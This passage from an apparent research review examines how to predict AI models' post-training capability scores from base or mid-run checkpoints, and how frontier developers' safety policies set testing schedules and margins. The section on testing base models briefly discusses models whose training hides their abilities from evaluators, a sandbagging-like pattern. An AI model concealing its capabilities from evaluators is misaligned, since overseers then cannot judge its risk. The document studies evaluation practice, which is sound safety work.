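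On knowledge questions, adding an average gain to the base score can predict less accurately than ignoring the base score. *No Second Run* includes six base models that had identical SFT. When each model's post-SFT score on MMLU-Pro is predicted from the other five, adding their average gain to its base score gives an average error of 9.1 points. Predicting the average of their post-SFT scores gives an error of only 2.9. A fitted line lowers the error to 2.5, and its prediction rises only about 0.23 points for each extra point of base score. Much of the spread in base scores came from the test format, so a rule that gives the base score little weight does better.

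### Checking a rule before relying on it

Any proposed correction should therefore have to beat a forecast that ignores the base score. It should also be tested on checkpoints later than those used to fit it, since those are what it will have to predict in practice. Leaving out single checkpoints at random is too easy a test, because the correction can be fitted to neighbours on both sides. When each of the 13 earlier 801-30B checkpoints is left out in turn, the fixed offset has an average error of 0.77 and is too low for 8 of them, which looks like ordinary scatter. Only the forward test, in which all six predictions were too low, shows that the offset was growing.

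After testing the correction on later checkpoints, the team can test it on a model that it left out of the fit entirely. This is much harder, and few teams have enough models to do it well. The team should write down the rule, the prompts and the post-training recipe before seeing the new model's score, since it's easy to find a rule that works once the score is known.

Measurement error can make a rule look better than it is. If a base score comes out two points too low by chance, every gain calculated from it will look two points too large. Duan measured this effect on competition maths by taking separate base samples for the two sides of each comparison. The estimated maximum correlation that any predictor could reach with the average gains fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for one starting model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other. The correlation between one existing checkpoint's gains and a new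 run's gains fell proportionally more, from 0.52 to 0.37 and from 0.34 to 0.28. A team should run the base test at least twice and keep one set of results for checking.

The test should report errors in points as well as correlations. In the same study, signals available before training explained 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy, about twice the share they explained for gains. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it includes the base model's existing ability, so a high correlation with final scores may be weak evidence that the correction works.

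#### Intervals from a few cases

A forecast isn't much use without an interval, but well-calibrated intervals based on a handful of cases are wide. If errors come in no particular order, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being larger than all n seen so far. That chance is 14% with six held-out checkpoints, and it takes 19 to reduce it to 5%. Even these figures are optimistic for the 801-30B run, where the fixed offset's largest error came at the last checkpoint in both groups.

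Corrections are less certain for new models. The shortfall after Yu and colleagues' light SFT looked steady across three models, but the 95% prediction interval for a fourth, assuming roughly normal errors, is 8.6 ± 7.6 points. The interval is far wider for a correction that starts from base scores. Based on the log-odds gains of the three pairs with an ASAP base score, the same calculation gives a new model with a base score of 34% a post-training score between 11% and 99%.

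#### Errors that understate ability

An average absolute error counts a forecast that is five points too high the same as one that is five points too low. For safety, the low forecast is usually much worse, because the developer may go on without precautions that the finished model needs. A validation report should therefore give the number of predictions that were too low, the average signed error and the largest shortfall. For the fixed offset in the 801-30B run, all 11 predictions were too low, by 1.14 points on average and 1.9 points at most. These figures show that the rule needs changing, which an average absolute error of 1.14 points would not show on its own.

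The preference can also be built into the fit. Zhang and colleagues wanted a curve above 98% of scores, so they used a loss function that penalises a score far above the curve about 49 times as much as one equally far below it. They also reported the direction of the error on later models, which showed them that newer models were scoring above the curve on maths more often than intended. A developer could fit a high percentile of the post-trained score in the same way, but would need more than five or ten pairs.

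### Predicting post-trained scores across model families

With so few pairs of its own, a developer may want to borrow from other people's models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how to combine public models that came from very different training runs. They collected ordinary benchmark scores for 77 base models in 21 families (a family is a set of related models, such as Llama 2 in its various sizes). Three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores. They then predicted a harder task from the three:

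log-odds of success = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

S₁ is close to general ability, S₂ emphasises reasoning and S₃ programming. Within a model family, each rises roughly linearly with the log of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but the formula for the harder task is the same for all of them.

The tests were demanding for their time. Ruan and colleagues fitted the rule to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. On two collections of agent tasks, the rule predicted GPT-4's score accurately when fitted only to models that performed no better than GPT-3.5. They also published some predictions in advance and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

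But the agent forecasts started from the benchmark scores of instruction-tuned models, so they did not predict post-trained performance from base models' scores. The researchers came closest to doing that in their work on prompting. They fitted one curve to base models' scores on school maths with plain prompts and another to their scores with step-by-step reasoning, and both curves predicted larger models' scores well. This correction is for a change of prompt with the weights fixed, and the researchers left fine-tuning to future work.

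Such relations can also go out of date. HumanEval had a large weight in their agent forecasts but was nearly useless for ranking Yu and colleagues' newer models. The comparison is loose because one study used scores from tuned models and the other used scores from base models.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, came closer to a correction by treating the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as two families. Each model has a level of each skill k:

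skill k = α(family, k) + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The β values differ by skill but are the same for every family, and only the starting level α differs between families. Each benchmark's score depends on its own weighted mix of the skills, with an allowance for guessing.

In the simplest version of the method, instruction tuning therefore shifts each benchmark's log-odds by

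δ(benchmark) = Σ over skills of [weight of the skill in the benchmark × (α tuned − α base)]

The rule gives each of 12 benchmarks its own shift but needs only three fitted numbers for the effect of tuning. That is an attractive compromise between using one shift for all benchmarks and fitting each one separately. The fitted shifts differed greatly by skill. Instruction following improved strongly in every model family the researchers plotted, while reasoning rose in some and fell in others. Those models date from before long reasoning became a standard part of post-training, so the reasoning shift is probably much larger now.

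Maia Polo and colleagues didn't test this use. When they predicted a tuned family, they removed its base version from the data. This made the test fairer for their purpose, but it means they never predicted a tuned model from its own base scores. Their method also usually needs results from at least one model in the target family. A mid-run checkpoint adds another mismatch, because t counts the tokens of finished models, which have been through late stages that the checkpoint hasn't reached.

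A successor, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), adds the prediction intervals that such forecasts need. It treats each family's starting levels as random draws from a common distribution, which makes it possible to give intervals for models that nobody has tested. The proof that its estimates converge on the true values requires the number of families to grow while the number of models in each stays fixed, so a developer with 20 checkpoints from one family can't count on this guarantee.

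Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve that uses compute alone, without the base score. When they fitted it to one period's models and checked it on the next period's, the share of scores below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so compute helped modestly. They checked the curve only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, and a frontier run by definition exceeds those amounts.

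Other work predicts how models rank better than it predicts their scores. RuDE, Li and colleagues' test of choosing between good and spoiled answers, had a correlation of 0.91 with tuned scores on complex instructions. Predicting scores from that correlation leaves an error with a standard deviation about 41% as large as that of the tuned scores across models. If the tuned scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval is about ±8 points. That is precise enough to tell a strong base model from a weak one, but too wide for most decisions about a threshold.

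### Can one fixed recipe give a stable correction?

All of these cross-family methods compare models that differ in data, recipes and test settings. A single developer can hold much of this constant by keeping the same SFT examples, graders and scaffold. It can then post-train several checkpoints of its last model and apply what it learns to the next one.

This would probably work better, because post-training seems to remove some of the noise in base scores. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models quite often scored below smaller ones, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. In the 801-30B run, post-SFT scores also climbed steadily while base scores fluctuated. Duan found that runs from one starting model can improve largely the same problems even when their recipes differ, so two nearby checkpoints given the same recipe should respond very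 similarly. Yu and colleagues' finding of a fairly steady shortfall after identical SFT supports this.

On this view, the base score is a weak predictor, and a developer should instead predict the post-trained score from loss, compute or a brief round of SFT. A successful prediction would have an error of about 0.43 points, which was the step curve's error in the earlier 801-30B group.

However, the gap varied even when the recipe was fixed and conditions were favourable. The 801-30B offset grew from 3.48 to 6.07 while the SFT, the tests and the stage of pre-training stayed the same. In Qin and colleagues' four models, identical SFT produced log-odds gains that differed by a factor of eight.

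Changes in the pre-training data can break a rule completely. Qin and colleagues tested their own model two-thirds of the way through each stage and again at the end, on conventional tests and on SWE-bench Verified under ASAP.

| Stage | Change in conventional average | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1, general pre-training | +0.25 | +2.23 |
| 2, better data and falling learning rate | +2.31 | +0.73 |
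| 3, agent records and longer context | +0.09 | +4.35 |
| 4, longer context again | −0.13 | +1.10 |

In stage 2, each extra point on the conventional tests came with about a third of a point on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, the SWE-bench Verified score should have risen by 0.03 points in stage 3, but it rose by 4.35. All of these are base model scores, measured before post-training. A correction from conventional tests to post-trained agent scores would therefore include this error plus the error in estimating what post-training adds.

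The recipe also rarely stays fixed for long. Developers change it because they have found a better one, and the old pairs don't include the gain from the new recipe. The weak agreement between Duan's two starting models suggests that a correction may not carry over to a new base model either.

The evidence favours a stable correction between checkpoints from the same stage of training that receive the same post-training, with an error of perhaps one or two points on broad averages of ordinary tests. When the correction is carried from a mid-run checkpoint to a new released model, the case against stability is stronger than the case for it. The most useful experiment would apply the same post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, to checkpoints from two successive large models and predict the second set of results from the first. *No Second Run* covers a single large run and stops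 at SFT, and Yu and colleagues' controlled comparison has only three finished base models, so neither can replace this experiment.

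## From a corrected score to a decision

Developers have to decide whether to continue a run while it is under way, using a correction that will be wrong by some amount. They therefore keep a safety margin between the corrected score and the level at which they would act, so that an ordinary error in the correction doesn't let the finished model pass that level unnoticed.

The correction estimates the likely post-trained score, and the margin allows for the chance that the actual score is higher. Both lower the mid-run score at which a team should act, so it helps to calculate them separately.

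### A worked example

Suppose a company has decided that a model needs stronger protection against theft once it can complete 60% of the tasks in a test of simulated cyberattacks. The company lightly fine-tunes a mid-run checkpoint, without training it to refuse, and the tuned copy scores 30%. Six earlier models' scores on the same test rose by an average of 0.90 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.30, between the same stage and their best post-trained versions. All these numbers are invented.

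If the errors are roughly normal, the 95% prediction interval for the next gain is 0.90 ± 0.83. A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, so adding the gain gives a forecast of 0.05 in log-odds, or 51%, with an interval from 31% to 71%. The table gives the same calculation for other scores. The actions are modelled on the first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which Anthropic (2023) set out what it would do after each kind of test result.

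| Score after light fine-tuning | Forecast (95% interval) | Chance of reaching 60% | Action if the protections are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% (11% to 39%) | under 1% | Continue, and test again on schedule |
| 30% | 51% (31% to 71%) | 16% | Pause and test more thoroughly |
| 45% | 67% (47% to 82%) | 80% | Stop until the protections are in place |
| 65% | 82% (67% to 91%) | already there | Lock down the weights and find out why earlier tests gave no warning |

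If the protections are already in place, the company can switch them on and keep training in all four cases. The forecast is mainly useful for working out how soon the protections have to be ready.

The company can also work backwards to the score that should set off the alarm:

log-odds of alarm score = log-odds of threshold − expected gain − margin

This gives 0.41 − 0.90 − 0.83 = −1.33, or a score of 21%. Without the margin, the company would act at 38%, the score at which the central forecast reaches 60%. The expected gain accounts for 22 of the 39 points between the alarm and the threshold, and the margin accounts for the other 17.

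A margin this wide causes false alarms. A checkpoint that scored 25% would trigger a pause even though its chance of reaching 60% is only about 6%. Whether such false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a pause would do compared with a missed warning.

The interval also covers only the kinds of error seen in the six earlier models. It doesn't allow for a better post-training recipe than theirs, or for techniques invented after the model's release. If each of these might add another 0.3 in log-odds, the alarm should go off at 13%.

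The method does not work with the public data on agentic tasks. Three models have both a post-trained score on SWE-bench Verified and a base score from ASAP, the protocol for running base models as agents. Based on their gains, the alarm for a threshold of 60% would be set at a base score of 0.8%. Almost any success would trigger it, so a company with no better data should prepare its protections without waiting for the score.

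### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, and the versions show how hard the gap has been to quantify. Its measure of progress, effective compute, counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.

| Version | When to test | How to elicit | Buffer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | At every 4x rise in effective compute, including mid-training, and every three months | Fine-tune mid-run models before testing them | 6x in effective compute |
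| 2.2, May 2025 | After a 4x rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated elicitation gains | Test without safety training, after at least basic fine-tuning for instructions, tools and fewer refusals | No number |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No compute interval, but a report on risks every three to six months | No specific rule | No number |

The 2023 version dealt with mid-run scores most directly. Anthropic warned that a model tested during training might do badly because it had not yet been through slow and expensive fine-tuning, or because performance might not rise steadily with compute partway through a run. It promised to fine-tune such models before testing them and to rely on the buffer to cover the remaining gap. It said it might give even mid-run models the full fine-tuning at higher levels of danger.

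The buffer was meant to put the warning level at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could have four times as much effective compute by the next, which would put it at two-thirds of the dangerous level. That would leave a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including the time it takes to run the tests and any improvement in post-training. The only reason Anthropic gave for choosing six was that it exceeded four, so that training could continue during testing.

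The same policy counted a model as dangerous if post-training worth less than 1% of its training cost could make it so. This limits an attacker's assumed spending but doesn't estimate how much ability that spending would add. The limit is also out of date. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% of its pre-training compute, so a 1% limit would have left out most of the training behind its 55-point gain on competition maths.

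Anthropic built a third allowance into the test of autonomy. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. A model with that success rate has a 65% chance of passing a given task under this rule. The allowance is sensible, but ten tries may be too few for a checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, base models needed an estimated four to 300 or so attempts to match their post-trained versions.

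Anthropic followed this schedule for a time. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that the company tested models mid-training if they reached the 4x mark and retested its most capable model every three months. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy lengthened the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It also dropped the 1% and 6x figures, because Anthropic judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

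Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic measured elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no better metric. In a full assessment, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and it had to leave a margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months. If it couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If the model was just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual 4x of further training.

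Version 2.2 also called for informal forecasts of how much elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, but the evidence does not yet support relying on them that way.

One rule in that version partly avoids the need for a correction. If the company could not adequately protect a model that required stronger security, it would compare later models with that model during pre-training and pause any that matched its effective compute. Both measurements come from pre-training, so the gains from post-training cancel out if they are the same for both models. If the newer model gets a better post-training recipe, the rule will trigger too late.

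The clearest number for post-training gains is in a footnote to version 2.2 about how to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Anthropic multiplied three annual rates of improvement (4.2 times for computing power, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3 for post-training) to get about 35. It cites references for the first two rates but calls the third an "informal estimate" and gives no data for it.

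Even so, it gives a way to check the old buffer. At 3x a year, post-training improves by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Multiplying by the 4x interval gives 5.3 for three months, which fits within a buffer of 6, and 6.9 for six months, which doesn't. So if Anthropic had kept a buffer when it moved from three months to six, it would have needed a larger one. A steady 3x rate also leaves out large jumps. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training alone was a gain equivalent to ten times more compute.

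A margin is worth having even if its size can't be set precisely. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the 2024 rewrite, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team said there had been "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk of crossing them to be low. The margin was large enough to cover the measurement error, which becomes less likely as models approach the thresholds.

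Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies on reasoned argument instead of numerical rules. Its regular reports cover released models and certain models in internal use, including any doing large-scale autonomous research. A checkpoint that isn't in use yet could therefore go from one report to the next without a published assessment. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints anyway, but this version doesn't commit it to testing them at any particular point in a run.

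### What the EU Code and other companies require

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can comply with the law in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later.

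Companies that sign the Code have to run "lighter-touch" tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, which they can define by training compute, time or stage of development. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation, unlike the full assessment that signatories must complete, at a minimum, before putting the model on the market. The test required for a mid-run checkpoint may therefore be the kind most likely to miss an ability. Under the Code, companies should look more closely if a light test gives cause for concern, but a score of zero caused by an unsuitable scaffold wouldn't prompt them to do so.

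The Code's rule on margins is better suited to the problem. It requires safety margins to account for improvements after the assessment, possible under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. In this case, checking historical accuracy means checking how far off a company's earlier corrections were. The Code also requires action when a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, so a company may have to act on a forecast before the measured score calls for it. It gives no figure for the margin or for expected post-training gains, and leaves companies to justify their own.

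METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's version might look like. In it, the company runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. METR doesn't present the draft as a recommendation, and the draft has a note for the company to add the reasons for these intervals.

A full test also takes time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If a four-month training run uses compute at a constant rate and a month of testing starts at the end of the first month, the model will have had twice as much compute by the time testing finishes. The company must either pause training during the test or include that doubling in its margin.

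OpenAI's decisions about an unfinished model depend on which threshold it may reach. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level can't be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" abilities also require safeguards during development, so a forecast of "Critical" has to come early enough for the company to prepare those safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in external use and some in internal use. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that the earlier framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

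Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds at levels of ability where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Like OpenAI's thresholds, they describe what a model can do and don't estimate what later training will add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Seven of the companies address full elicitation and nine address the timing of tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI are in both groups.

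### Whether to test base models at all

Safety researchers disagree about whether base models are worth testing for danger at all.

Those in favour worry that post-training can hide abilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests teaches it not to show what it knows, but may leave the knowledge intact. If a chess program were trained to give its trainer a close game but punished whenever it won, its results would make it look weaker than it is, and a test from before that training could reveal the difference. Supporters also point out that some skills appear in the training data mainly as documents, such as records of chess games, and that a base model may show these skills best by continuing a document.

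The main objection to testing base models is that they do badly at the long tasks that matter most. Opponents usually cite METR's results for GPT-4 before and after post-training. Developers want their products to be good at programming and at working as agents, so they use post-training to strengthen these abilities and have little reason to suppress them. Refusal is a problem for subjects such as bioweapons, but opponents expect a small amount of fine-tuning to remove it. They would rather test a "helpful-only" model, trained to do every task as well as possible without safety restrictions.

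Supporters of base-model tests largely accept that such a model would score higher, perhaps much higher. Some are uneasy about creating it at all, since its theft would be more dangerous. Supporters also worry that reinforcement learning might strengthen an ability and hide it at the same time. A base-model test can't address that concern, because the stronger ability wouldn't exist yet when the base model was tested.

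For agentic tasks, the evidence strongly favours the helpful-only model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base score of zero on SWE-bench Verified did not predict how well it would do after post-training. Policies have moved in the same direction, with Anthropic requiring tests without safety training in version 2.2 of its policy and the Code calling for evaluators to be given the version with the fewest safety measures.

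The case for testing base models is stronger for factual knowledge. Both DeepSeek-V4 models scored lower on short factual questions after post-training when they answered without long reasoning. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge takes little compute to run on any checkpoint. If the base model beats the helpful-only version on it, the team should find out whether the later training has hidden some of the model's knowledge.

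In the middle of a run, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. No helpful-only version exists yet, but the team can make a rough one by lightly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint on data that contains no refusals. It can then test that copy on agentic tasks and the original checkpoint on knowledge questions.

### How quickly a margin goes out of date

A margin shrinks even if the checkpoint stays in storage, because other people keep finding better ways to use and post-train models. Anthropic's old buffer had a factor of 1.5 left after a 4x rise in compute. If post-training improves by 3x a year, that remaining margin lasts a little over four months.

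Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for a change in the pace of progress. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

If the pace of progress doubled, a margin would last half as long. At Anthropic's older estimate of 35x a year for overall progress, a sixfold margin covers about six months, and at twice that pace about three. These figures are rough because the 35x estimate covers 2018 to early 2024 and includes the informal figure for post-training. It also describes successive models, which benefit from more computing power and better pre-training. A stored checkpoint gains only from better post-training, tools and inference-time compute, so its margin should shrink more slowly. But if post-training sped up as much as everything else, the factor of 1.5 would last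 only about two months.

Rules based on the calendar don't adjust to such a change. If the pace doubled, six months would bring as much elicitation gain as a year did before. Reports that come every three to six months have the same problem, as does a correction fitted to last year's models, which would tend to predict scores that are too low. A margin has to last until the next test, so it would make sense to set it by the pace the company expects as well as the pace it has observed.

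A company could also measure the ageing directly by keeping one old base checkpoint, applying each new post-training recipe to it and running the same tests every time. Because the starting weights are always the same, any rise in the score comes from better post-training and elicitation. The company could then subtract that rise from its margins and retest when the remaining margin is too small, without waiting for a scheduled date. Publishing the results would help outsiders judge how fast the margins are shrinking, although Anthropic allows itself to redact technical details of its models and training methods from its public risk reports.
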